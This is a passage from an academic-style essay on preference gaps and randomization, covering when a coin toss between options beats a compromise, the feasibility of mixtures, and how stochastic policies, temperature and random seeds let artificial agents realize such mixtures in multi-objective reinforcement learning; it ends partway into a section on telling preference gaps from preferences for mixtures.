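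The rule that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody is not safe when lives can be incomparable, because it can rank outcomes in a cycle. Let a⁻ and b⁻ be slightly worse versions of lives a and b. Under this rule, (a, a) is better than (a⁻, b), which is better than (b, b⁻), which is better than (b⁻, a⁺), which is better than (a, a). So one can't safely use the rule to object that two artists' lives of type a⁺ are better than one a and one b because the first person gains and the second doesn't lose.

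Scores show how close this is to the case of C. Suppose that a scores 10, a⁺ 11 and b 4 on one valuation, that a scores 4, a⁺ 5 and b 10 on another, and that the value of an outcome is the sum of the scores of the two lives.

| | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| One a and one b (either result of Lottery 1) | 14 | 14 |
| Both a⁺ | 22 | 10 |
| Both b | 8 | 20 |
| Lottery 2 | 15 | 15 |

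Giving one person each life corresponds to C. Neither outcome in Lottery 2 is better than it on both valuations, but an even mixture of the two is.

This argument assumes much less than the puzzle about Mira. It doesn't require anyone to value anything linearly or be risk-neutral. It also doesn't use Independence, so restricting Independence doesn't answer it. Lederman's proof that his restricted theory is consistent assumed, in effect, that each person's possible lives form a complete ranking. Tarsney and colleagues show that without a complete ranking, the theory breaks down under plausible further assumptions.

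The argument also applies beyond careers. In population ethics, b can stand for never existing, and a for a life whose addition makes a population neither better nor worse. Lottery 1 then creates exactly one of two people, and Lottery 2 creates both or neither, with a slight improvement if both exist. Several theories of population ethics imply gaps of this kind. Replacing each person with a group extends the argument to gaps between equality and total welfare.

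### What a defender of gaps can reply

A defender could reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians already do, because it favours a lottery that leaves one of two people slightly above 1 and the other at 0 over a lottery that gives both 1 or both 0. But that objection doesn't apply here, since Lottery 2 gives both people the same life however the coin lands. A better reason is that people don't benefit from how their lives might have gone, so a lottery may not be good for anyone in the relevant sense. Tarsney and colleagues take this seriously but note that it isn't specific to gaps.

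It may also seem backwards to let principles about lotteries decide whether an artist's life is better than a banker's, because the comparison between the lives is presumably more basic and the principles should be consistent with it. This is similar to Lederman's point about dollar bills, and Tarsney and colleagues list it among the reasons someone might continue to accept preference gaps.

They also show that Negative Dominance and Personal Good conflict even without gaps when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes. In their example, the population may be 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, with no upper limit. The newest group, which always outnumbers everyone else by one, has lives worth −1, and all the others have lives worth 1, so the total is always −1. But the probabilities of the different sizes are set so that anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life. A second lottery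 reverses the signs, so the total is always 1 and anyone who exists has only a one-third chance of a good life. Personal Good favours the first lottery, while a utilitarian who accepts Negative Dominance can't rank it higher. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions unrelated to gaps, which makes exceptions elsewhere easier to accept.

Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural move for someone committed to gaps is to drop Negative Dominance. They suggest a weaker replacement that keeps some of its appeal. Under this replacement, one lottery is better than another only if, on every complete ranking that fills in the gaps acceptably, some prize of the first is better than some prize of the second. The prizes can differ from ranking to ranking. In the two-person case, both people having a⁺ is best on the rankings that place artists at least level with bankers, and both having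 b is best on the others.

Preference by unanimous valuations satisfies this replacement automatically, because on any one valuation a lottery is worth more than another only if at least one of its prizes is worth more than one of the other's. The toss between careers also satisfies it, because on each valuation one of the careers beats C, though not always the same one.

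## What must hold for a mixture to count as an available act?

An agent that rejects Negative Dominance can prefer a coin toss between A and B to C. Under maximality, this preference counts against C only if the agent can choose the toss. The agent may have no way to bring about a lottery over the options on a menu, even if the lottery is easy to describe.

In *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) distinguish mixtures an agent can conceive of from feasible ones. Theorists often assume that an agent can rank every mixture, but this concerns only what the agent can conceive of. A mixture is feasible if the agent can commit to letting a random device choose its action. The agent needs a suitable device and a way to hold itself to the result, and randomizing must not use up the whole gain it brings.

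### A device with suitable chances

The agent must know the device's chances, at least roughly. If A and B are bets on the urn, the toss is better than C whenever the chance of A is strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, so the coin can be slightly biased. The agent doesn't need to know the exact bias. If it knows only that the chance of A is between 0.35 and 0.65, the toss is still better than C on every valuation.

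One throw of a drawing pin of completely unknown bias isn't good enough. If the pin gives A a chance of only 0.1 and the first state has a probability of 0.75, the mixture is worth 0.3. But the agent can use John von Neumann's trick of throwing the pin twice. The agent takes A if the pin lands point up and then point down, takes B if it lands the other way round, and otherwise starts again. The two orders are equally likely whatever the bias, as long as the throws are independent and the bias stays the same.

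The result must also be independent of the uncertain state, as Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*. Suppose A wins only in the first state and B only in the second. A device picks A with chance 0.3 in the first state and 0.7 in the second, and otherwise picks B. If the states are equally likely, the overall chance of A is 0.5, as with a fair coin. But the agent has only a 30% chance of winning in either state and would do better with C. With the opposite correlation, it would have a 70% chance of winning. Zollman calls a device that always picked the better option "effectively magical", because the agent would be choosing on the basis of a state it doesn't know.

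If A and B are careers and only the agent's values are unsettled, the device has no uncertain state to depend on. Only the chance of A matters, and it has to be between 0.4 and 0.6.

Ordinary devices often meet these conditions. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, suggests that for some tasks it is enough to check whether the second hand of a clock shows an odd or even number. A penalty kicker needs a choice that the goalkeeper can't predict, which is a stricter requirement than in the urn case, where no opponent is trying to predict the choice.

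### Raiffa's coin and the order of events

In 1961, Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) presents his argument with two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other contains green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. A person bets on white, green or yellow, and wins if a ball of that colour is drawn from its urn.

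Many people bet on white because they know its chance. No single probability function supports this choice, because if yellow has a probability of at most 49%, green has at least 51%. Raiffa suggests tossing a fair coin and betting on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whichever colour comes out of the second urn, the person has a 50% chance of having bet on it, which is better than the 49% chance from betting on white. White corresponds to C, and green and yellow correspond to A and B.

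The argument starts with the ball's colour and then moves to the coin. Someone who dislikes unknown chances can start with the coin instead. After heads, she has a bet on green, and after tails, a bet on yellow. Either way she doesn't know her chance of winning, so the toss seems only to have given her one of the two bets she wanted to avoid.

Whether the coin is tossed before or after the state is fixed makes no difference to an agent whose preferences follow its valuations, because each valuation gives the toss the same expected utility either way. The order can matter to an agent that ranks options by their lowest expected utility. Before the coin is tossed to choose between A and B, this agent assigns the toss 0.5. If the agent sees the coin land and then applies its rule again, it assigns 0.25 to whichever bet it has. Tossing the coin after the state is fixed helps only if this removes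 the chance to reconsider, for example because someone else tosses the coin and places the bet.

The main reply to Raiffa is therefore that the person may be unable to make the coin bet. As Kuzmics and colleagues explain, standard theories of ambiguity aversion, including Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences, forbid betting on white when the coin bet is also an option and permit it otherwise. Someone may have no suitable coin, or she may expect to reconsider when it lands, perhaps tossing it again and again and finally betting on white. Raiffa shows that the coin bet is better than white, but this doesn't make white a mistake for someone who can't commit to the coin.

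Kuzmics and colleagues tested this in an experiment. Some participants could choose a coin bet, for which a third party would toss a coin after the balls were drawn from the urns. Others could only imagine a toss and then bet on a colour themselves. Some participants watched a video explaining that the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. Some also watched a second video, which explained that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed.

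| Share betting on white | No coin bet on offer | Coin bet on offer |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% |
| Video on the 50% chance | 27% | 29% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% |

After both videos, people were much less likely to bet on white if they could choose the coin bet. This supports the reply to Raiffa, but each group had only 44 to 60 people. The researchers also decided to test this difference after seeing the data. The video on the 50% chance seems to have made some people less willing to bet on white even when they had no coin bet. When the coin bet was available, 23% still bet on white after both videos, which neither expected utility theory nor the standard theories of ambiguity aversion permit.

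### Holding to the draw

Suppose the coin toss selects A. The agent preferred the toss to C, but it has no preference between A and C. If C is still available, the agent can switch to it without going against its preferences.

How much this matters depends on what the agent does next. The table gives average scores for four ways of using a fair coin. C scores 0.4 on both.

| What the agent does after the toss | First score | Second score | Compared with C |
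|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps whatever the coin selects | 0.5 | 0.5 | preferred |
| Switches to C half the time, after either result | 0.45 | 0.45 | preferred |
| Always switches to C | 0.4 | 0.4 | the same |
| Switches to C whenever the coin selects A | 0.2 | 0.7 | preference gap |

If the agent always switches, it gains nothing from the toss. If it switches half the time whatever the result, it keeps half the gain. Switching after only one result is worse, because an agent that keeps B but always exchanges A for C is in effect tossing a coin between B and C, which is worth only 0.325 when the first state has probability 0.75. If it always keeps B, it can exchange A for C up to about 57% of the time and still prefer the arrangement to C. In the careers example, the limit is one third.

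Zollman raises a more general objection to mixtures. An agent that strictly prefers a mixture to one of its prizes will feel worse off if it gets that prize, and will want to toss the coin again. It would rather not know the result. In one of his examples, a traveller asks a friend to book one of two flights by tossing a coin, and is disappointed as soon as the friend announces the result.

The objection applies fully to an agent that ranks options by their lowest expected utility. Once the coin selects A, this agent prefers another toss to A. If it can't toss again, it prefers C. An agent with preference gaps is less unstable. It has no preference between A and another toss, or between A and C, so it has nothing to regret, but its preferences also give it no reason to stay with A.

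An agent that follows E-admissibility can't fall back on C while A and B are both still available. But it may still exchange A for B. If it does so whenever the coin selects A, and keeps B otherwise, it always ends up with B, which may be worth as little as 0.25. So the agent also needs to keep whichever act the coin selects.

An agent can ensure that the result of a randomization is carried out by having someone else do it, as the traveller's friend does, or by making a choice it can't reverse. It may also carry out its earlier plans when it has no preference against doing so. Whether a rational agent can be resolute in this way also matters to money-pump arguments.

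### What mixing may cost

The toss beats C by 0.1, so the loss from mixing must be less than that. The loss may come from a fee, a delay or the trouble of arranging for someone to carry out the result. It also narrows the range of suitable coins. With a loss of 0.06, the chance of A must be between 0.42 and 0.58 for the bets and between 0.46 and 0.54 for the careers. If the agent expects to switch to C half the time, the loss must be less than 0.05.

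The margin is often smaller. In Raiffa's example, it is one percentage point, so the coin bet isn't worth taking if it costs more than a hundredth of the prize.

Tossing a coin can also change the prizes. Zollman imagines a judgmental acquaintance offering someone two cookies. If she takes the larger one, he will think her greedy, and if she takes the smaller one, he will accuse her of false modesty. But he will approve if she tosses a coin. The toss gives her a cookie together with his good opinion, which she can't get by picking a cookie herself, so it is a new option and not a mixture of the original two.

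Tossing a coin can also make a prize worse. Someone might feel less committed to a legal career if she chose it by coin toss, and Icard cites evidence that people are reluctant to leave grave moral decisions to chance even when the options seem equally good. In such cases, one should score the toss separately rather than assume its value is the average of A's and B's.

### One decision or many

Expected utility is meant to measure what a lottery is worth on a single occasion, so the toss is worth 0.5 even if it happens only once and gives the agent either A or B, with nothing in between. An agent that accepts Independence therefore has reason to prefer even one toss to C.

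Repetition matters more to someone who accepts Negative Dominance. Suppose she is planning two evenings and can spend each on legal work, music or a compromise, with the same scores as the careers. If scores add up across evenings, one evening of law and one of music score (1, 1), while two evenings of the compromise score (0.8, 0.8). She can prefer the varied plan without any lottery. Negative Dominance also no longer rules out preferring a coin toss each evening to two evenings of the compromise, because the tosses may give her one evening of law and one of music.

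With repeated decisions, the agent may not need a coin. If it can place two bets on the same draw from the urn, it can bet once on black and once on white and be sure of winning 1. With two separate urns, that plan is riskier because the first urn might contain few black balls and the second few white ones. The two bets might then be worth only 0.5 in total, while C would pay 0.8. Tossing a separate coin for each urn is worth 1 on every valuation.

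### Tossing a coin whenever there is a gap

So far the agent has tossed a coin because it prefers the toss to C. It might also toss a coin because it has no preference and has to choose something. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. selection*, shows that systematically randomizing between options with a preference gap can lead to a chain of decisions that loses money. The agent can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one option instead. When the agent is indifferent between the options, randomizing is no worse than selecting one.

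The chain is a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face.

In a simple version, the agent has A, and a trader offers to exchange it for C and deduct 0.05 from both scores. There is still a preference gap, so the agent tosses a fair coin. If it accepts, the trader offers A back for another deduction of 0.05, and there is a gap again. The agent can't recover earlier deductions, so they don't affect the next comparison. On average it loses 0.025 per offer on each score, or 1 after 40 offers, which equals the difference between A's two scores.

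If an agent gives up what it has only for an offer it prefers, it pays nothing. An indifferent agent also refuses to pay, because it prefers keeping what it has to paying for something equally good. It may toss a coin to decide on a free exchange, but it loses nothing either way.

Danan's result is a reason not to toss a new coin at every opportunity, but it gives the agent no reason to choose C over a single toss between A and B, because the agent prefers that toss to C on every valuation. An agent that tosses once and keeps what the coin selected responds to the trader's later offers just as it would if it had deliberately chosen A or B. The money pump therefore gives the agent a practical reason to keep what the coin selected, which its preference between A and C doesn't provide.

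### Icard's two reasons to randomize

On the usual Bayesian view, an agent has one probability function and randomizing is useful only for breaking ties. Icard points out that the argument for this view applies to any measure of value on which a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its prizes. Anyone who thinks randomizing can be strictly better has to reject this limit on the value of mixtures or change the problem. Icard defends two reasons for randomizing.

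One reason to randomize is that the agent may have to act before it has worked out what to believe. A footballer taking a penalty has no time to form a reliable estimate of which way the goalkeeper will dive. If picking a side at random gives him an even chance of choosing the right one, and nothing else he has thought of looks better, he should pick at random. With more time to think, he might find a better plan that doesn't involve randomizing.

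An agent with preference gaps resembles the penalty taker but may have all the time it wants. If the evidence about an urn doesn't settle how many balls are black, the agent can't work out the number by thinking longer. Its reason for preferring the toss to C can therefore last longer than Icard's first reason suggests.

His other reason is limited memory, and it applies even to an agent that can work out the best plan without effort. In one example, an agent watches a coin being tossed and guesses whether its chance of heads is 0.99 or 0.9, which are equally likely. The agent can remember only its current guess. Without randomizing, the best it can do is guess 0.99 until it first sees tails and guess 0.9 from then on. Its guess has about a 68% chance of being right after 100 tosses, but barely more than a 50% chance after 500, because even the 0.99 coin will almost certainly have landed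 tails by then.

The agent does better if, whenever it is guessing 0.9 and sees heads, it returns to guessing 0.99 with probability about 3%. It is then right about 77% of the time, however long it watches. No lottery over fixed rules with the same memory can match this, since after 500 tosses all those rules do little better than chance.

Another of Icard's examples involves a driver who approaches 35 stop signs. Running a sign has a 10% chance of a fine that costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop 32 times, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but the driver can't remember what he did at earlier signs. Always stopping costs about 28.1, and never stopping has an expected cost of about 71. Running each sign with probability 10% lowers the expected cost to about 27.4. A single toss between always stopping and never stopping would not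 help, because its expected cost would be between 28.1 and 71. The driver gains by making a separate draw at each sign, because he can then stop at most signs and run a few, which neither fixed rule allows.

Zollman considers a similar case the strongest argument for randomizing, but worries that the agent won't stick to its plan. A forgetful professor must turn off the road at the second of two identical barns. Turning there is worth 3, turning at the first is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 1. If she plans to turn at each barn with probability 1/4, her plan is worth 9/8 when she sets out, compared with 1 for never turning. When she sees a barn, the probability that it is the second is 3/7, so turning for certain is worth 9/7. Zollman concludes that she will abandon the plan. But following the plan is also worth 9/7 at that point, because it is worth 9/8 if this is the first barn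 and 3/2 if it is the second. If she expects to follow the plan at any later barn, she loses nothing by following it now.

Limited memory can also make a single draw harder to carry out. A career takes years, and someone who forgot the coin's result and tossed again every month would keep switching between law and music, which might be more like C than like A or B. Artificial agents face the same issue if they follow stochastic policies, which set their chances of taking each action in each situation.

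### Which lottery belongs on the menu

A mixture belongs on the menu if the agent can do something now that will give it each prize with the stated chance in every state, without changing the prizes. An imperfect toss can still count against C. The agent should consider the lottery the toss would actually produce, including the cost and the agent's tendency to switch.

Suppose the agent would switch to C with chance s after either result, and that mixing reduces the value by k. The toss is then worth 0.5 − 0.1s − k on every valuation. If s is 0.3 and k is 0.05, this is 0.42, so the agent prefers the toss to C, and C is impermissible under maximality. If s is 0.6 and k is unchanged, the toss is worth 0.39, and C is permissible again.

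The agent may not be able to predict its own switching this well. If it can't rule out that it would always give up A for C and always keep B, then the toss is worth less than C on some of the valuations it leaves open. It would then have a preference gap between the toss and C, even if its coin were fair and free.

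## Which mixtures of trajectories can an artificial agent's policy produce?

An artificial agent can have a built-in randomizing device, because its policy can assign a probability to each action instead of selecting a single one. The agent's options are then policies, and a mixture of trajectories is available only if some policy produces it.

### From a policy to a lottery

Researchers usually model such an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action determine the expected reward and the chance of each possible next state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. In long runs, researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay.

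The chance of a trajectory is the product of the chances the policy gives its actions and the chances the process gives its states. If the policy takes action a with chance 0.6, the process then moves to a particular state with chance 0.5, and the policy takes action b there with chance 0.2, that trajectory has a chance of 0.06. The agent sets only the chances of its own actions, so it can't produce every lottery over trajectories. If action a leads to either of two states with equal chances, no policy can make that action lead to one of them for certain.

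### Why the corners are deterministic policies

A policy's occupancy measure x(s, a) is the average number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state, the expected return is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions.

*Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states the standard result for runs of fixed length. A list of numbers, with an entry for each state and action at each step, is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it meets these linear conditions: no entry is negative, the run starts in the right state, and the agent acts in each state as often as it arrives there. Dividing each entry by the total for its state at that step gives the probability with which the policy chooses that action.

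A weighted average of two lists that meet these conditions also meets them. So if one policy has expected return V and another has W, each weighted average of V and W is the expected return of some policy. The same is true if the returns are vectors.

Averaging the action chances doesn't always produce this policy. Suppose one policy has a robot turn left at a junction and pick up a box there. The other has it turn right, but would have it ignore the box if it went left. If a fair coin decides which policy the robot follows, it goes left half the time and always picks up the box when it does. Averaging the action chances would make it ignore the box on half of its visits. The averaged occupancy measure gives the right chances, because the policy that would ignore the box never reaches it and so adds nothing to the entries for that location.

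The occupancy measures form a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the polytope's corners are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Part of the proof uses the fact that, for any corner, some reward function makes that corner the only optimum. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure.

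Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the achievable expected returns in a discounted problem also form a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. But some deterministic policies may lie inside this polytope, because different occupancy measures can give similar expected returns.

*Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes a problem with m states and two actions in each, where the deterministic policies give 2^m different expected totals, or more than a billion for 30 states. Li and colleagues prove that neighbouring corners of the Pareto front almost always differ in the action taken in just one state, so their algorithm can start at one corner and move along the edges instead of checking every policy. An agent can therefore usually reach any point on an edge by randomizing in that state.

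### One draw or many

An agent can draw a policy at the start of a run and follow it throughout, or it can randomize at every step. Suppose a run has two steps, with actions a and b available at each. The table compares a single fair draw between "always a" and "always b" with a separate fair coin toss at each step.

| Trajectory | One draw per run | One toss per step |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/2 | 1/4 |
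| ab | 0 | 1/4 |
| ba | 0 | 1/4 |
| bb | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The agent takes a once and b once on average under either method. If each action has a fixed reward and the rewards add up, the expected returns are the same.

Drawing once per run and tossing a coin at every step can differ in value if the agent values whole trajectories. Suppose the legal career, aa, scores (1, 0) on the two utility functions, the musical career, bb, scores (0, 1), and switching halfway ruins both careers and scores (0.2, 0.2). One fair draw per run is then worth (0.5, 0.5), but a fair toss at every step is worth only (0.35, 0.35). The compromise job C scores 0.4 on both, which is better than tossing at every step but worse than drawing once. An agent that can randomize only by a separate toss at each step therefore can't choose the even mixture of aa and bb over C.

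The difference depends on what the agent can remember and which plans it can draw, as well as on when it randomizes. An agent that remembers its first action can toss a coin at the first step and repeat the result at the second, which gives only aa and bb. An agent that draws once from all four plans can reproduce the separate tosses. This equivalence is an instance of Kuhn's theorem, which *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) states for Markov decision processes in general. The theorem assumes that the agent has unlimited memory and may draw from every deterministic plan, including those that depend on the run's history.

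An agent without memory can match another policy's expected return, but not always its lottery over trajectories. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, under mild conditions, every policy has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. They illustrate this with a process that has one state and two actions, one that continues the run and one that ends it.

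For example, an agent that continues nine times and then stops always has runs of ten steps. Without discounting, its memoryless counterpart has a 10% chance of stopping at each step. Its runs also last ten steps on average, but only about 4% last exactly ten, while 10% end at the first step and 12% last more than twenty. The two policies have the same expected return whatever the reward for each action. But if a run ends when the agent is shut down, the first policy fixes the time of shutdown, while the second produces a lottery over shutdown times.

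An agent can also redraw which policy it follows at intervals. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies processes that run forever, uses a policy that randomly picks a component policy each time the process returns to a certain state and follows it until the next return. The probability of picking a component policy can differ from the share of time the agent spends following it. If one of two policies takes three times as long to return as the other, an agent that picks each with equal probability follows the slower one three-quarters of the time.

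When only the expected values of d scores matter, an agent can match any achievable combination of them by drawing from at most d + 1 deterministic plans. Main and Randour prove this for scores that may depend on whole trajectories, provided each has a finite expectation under every policy. With two utility functions, the agent never needs more than three plans. The plans may need memory. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies when drawing from finitely many plans is enough in processes that eventually stop.

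Main and Randour give the example of a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train that a strike may delay. She wants a better than 90% chance of arriving within 40 units of time and an average journey time below 27. No deterministic plan achieves both, but she can achieve them by randomizing between always trying the train and trying the train twice before taking the bicycle.

### When C is worth keeping

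In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards. In the multi-objective version, each reward is a vector with one number per objective. A, B and C form a one-step problem of this kind, with one state and three actions whose rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4).

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, ask which policies designers should keep when they don't yet know how the user will trade off the objectives. If the user will maximize a weighted sum, the designer needs a convex coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every set of weights. Here A and B are enough, because no weighted sum ranks C first, even though C is on the Pareto front.

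The survey uses some terms differently from decision theorists. Its "convex hull" contains the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights, so it corresponds to the E-admissible options rather than to the menu with all its mixtures. The Pareto front corresponds to the maximal options.

A user may also combine the objectives in some other way. In an example from the survey, a mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two clients, even though no weighted sum favours it. Roijers and colleagues assume only that the user's score never falls when the expected reward on every objective stays the same or rises. The table shows what the designer has to keep under this assumption for A, B and C.

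| How the user combines the objectives | Deterministic policies only | Stochastic policies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A and B | A and B |
| Any increasing function of the averages | A, B and C | A and B, to be mixed as needed |

So C is worth keeping only if the user might not use a weighted sum and the policy has to be deterministic. If the policy can be stochastic, the designer can use a mixture policy, which picks one deterministic policy at random and follows it. Roijers and colleagues use this term and credit the idea to a 2009 paper by Vamplew and three co-authors. Choosing between A and B with equal probability is one such policy, and it is better than C.

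A deterministic policy can also sometimes replace C if the problem has many steps. Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the same three actions and alternates between A and B, starting with A. With discount factor γ, its total on the second objective is γ/(1 − γ²), while always taking C gives 0.4/(1 − γ). Alternating is better on both objectives when γ exceeds 2/3. When γ is below 2/3, alternating does worse than C on the second objective because B's reward comes too late.

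The case for a convex coverage set depends on someone learning the weights before choosing a policy. In the survey's example, a transport planner will know the price of pollution credits by the time a timetable has to run. An agent with lasting preference gaps may have to act with its weights still unsettled. It can't wait to find out whether A or B is best, so it can't rule out C on the ground that C will turn out not to be best. But if it can use a stochastic policy, it can choose a fair draw between A and B, which it prefers to C even with its weights unsettled.

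*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that when policies may be stochastic, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum with every weight above zero. When policies must be deterministic, weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies, as they miss C. The result for stochastic policies fits the earlier result that maximality and E-admissibility agree for open credal sets once a finite menu includes its mixtures, because the set of all positive weights is open.

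Weights still give the designer little control over the mixture. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, and with any other weights either A or B alone ranks first. Qiu and colleagues instead recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective. Ignoring a tiny correction term, a weight of 0.6 on the first objective's shortfall selects the mixture that gives A a 60% chance. If the weights are equal and only deterministic policies are allowed, the same rule selects C, whose largest shortfall is 0.6, compared with 1 for A and B.

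### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

A function that isn't a weighted sum can be applied to a policy in two ways. One can average the reward vectors over all possible runs and score the result, or score each run and average the scores. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that the two methods are equivalent for weighted sums but can otherwise lead to different optimal policies. Suppose the score is the lower of the two numbers in the reward vector.

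| Policy | Average reward | Score of the average | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair draw between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

The fair draw is best if one scores the average result across runs. If one instead scores each run and then averages, the draw is no better than A or B, because every run gives 0 on one of the objectives. C is then best even though the agent can randomize. So the rule that a designer can discard C when stochastic policies are allowed depends on scoring the average result.

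*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that scoring the average is more common in multi-objective learning, while averaging the scores amounts to maximizing expected utility. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) recommends averaging the scores when each run matters on its own. For example, a patient weighing a cure against side effects cares about her own treatment, not the average over all patients. Scoring the average makes more sense when the results of many runs accumulate. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) therefore defines coverage sets separately for each method.

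What the two numbers measure therefore matters for an agent with preference gaps. If they are the scores of two utility functions, as with the careers, expected utility requires averaging them, and the draw is better than C on both. If they are quantities of two goods, the agent still needs a utility function to combine them. One of the functions the agent leaves open might be the lower of the two quantities. C would then be E-admissible even with every mixture on the menu, because that function ranks C first.

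Scoring the average by its lower number also violates Independence. A isn't preferred to B, since both score 0, but an even mixture of A and B is preferred to B. For an agent that averages the scores of a single utility function, Main and Randour prove that some deterministic plan always does at least as well as randomizing, provided the expected utility is always finite.

That plan may have to depend on the rewards already received. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent has already received either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and can add (4, 4) or (0, 5). If its score is the lower of the two totals and there is no further discounting, it should add (0, 5) to (5, 0), for a score of 5, and (4, 4) to (3, 3), for a score of 7. Always adding (4, 4) would score only 4 after (5, 0), and always adding (0, 5) would score only 3 after (3, 3).

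Research on fairness between objectives often scores a policy by its average result on each objective. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for a concave welfare function, which favours balanced results, some stochastic policy does at least as well as the best deterministic one. This is a weak claim, since deterministic policies are special cases of stochastic ones, but a stochastic policy can do strictly better. If the lower average gets a weight of 0.7 and the higher one 0.3, A and B each score 0.3, C scores 0.4 and the fair draw scores 0.5. But the draw is fair only on average. If the two numbers are benefits to two people, each run gives everything to one of them.

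### Temperature, seeds and deterministic deployment

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts them first. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks it.

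Suppose a model chooses between A and B with a single token and gives A a probability of 0.58. For the resulting mixture to beat C, the probability of A must be between 0.3 and 0.7 for the bets on the urn and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the careers.

| Temperature | Chance of A | Better than C for the bets? | Better than C for the careers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.58 | yes | yes |
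| 0.5 | 0.66 | yes | no |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | no |

Whoever sets the temperature can therefore change whether the agent's own randomizing counts against C. Raising the temperature moves the odds towards even, but a real model has thousands of possible tokens, so a very high temperature also makes it produce nonsense.

When a choice takes several steps, temperature applies at each one. Suppose that at temperature 1 an agent chooses a or b with equal chances at the first step and repeats its choice at the second with a chance of 0.9. It then switches in 10% of runs, compared with 25% at temperature 2 and about 1% at temperature 0.5. If switching ruins a career, a lower temperature gives a better lottery over trajectories. But at temperature 0 the software has to break the tie at the first step, and if it always breaks it the same way, the agent always produces the same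 trajectory.

Software usually takes its random numbers from a generator whose whole output depends on a starting number, the seed. Drawing a new seed for each run therefore amounts to drawing one deterministic plan for the run, even though the software uses the generator at every step. Kuhn's theorem suggests that this can produce the same lotteries as randomizing each action, but the theorem assumes unlimited memory. Main and Randour (2022) prove in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* that with finite memory, randomizing only at the start can produce fewer lotteries than randomizing each action. For example, forty choices between a and b allow about 1.1 trillion sequences, and a 32-bit seed can select at most one in 256 of them. This limit has little effect on expected scores, since an agent with two utility functions needs to mix only three plans.

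Reusing a seed matters more. If a developer runs a thousand copies of an agent in the same situation with the same seed, they all choose A or all choose B. If the developer drew the seed at random, each copy was beforehand as likely to choose A as it would have been with its own seed, but the results no longer average out across copies. An agent that can work out what its generator will produce doesn't have a lottery. If the software resets the generator to the same seed before every step, an agent that meant to toss a separate coin at each step will produce only aa or bb.

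Some developers may want a deterministic agent for good reasons, such as in clinical treatment, where Roijers and colleagues note that choosing by coin toss may be unethical. A deterministic policy can still produce a mixture if the state includes something random and irrelevant, such as the second hand of a clock. Otherwise, the agent has only A, B and C available in a one-step problem.

A designer who discards C because a mixture beats it should therefore check that the deployed agent will randomize. Suppose the designer scores each policy by the lower number in its average, and trains one that takes A with probability 0.58 and B otherwise. This policy scores 0.42, slightly more than C's 0.4. If the policy then runs at temperature 0, it always takes A and scores 0.

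## Does choosing at random reveal a preference gap or a preference for the mixture?

An agent that picks A about half the time and B the rest may have a preference gap between them. But it may also be indifferent, or it may prefer a lottery between A and B to getting either one for certain. It might also slightly prefer A and often make mistakes. Its choices between A and B can look the same in all these cases, so an observer has to offer it other choices to find out why it randomizes.

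### Choices that separate the explanations

Let L be a lottery, run by someone else, that gives an even chance of A or B. The table shows what each kind of agent would choose.

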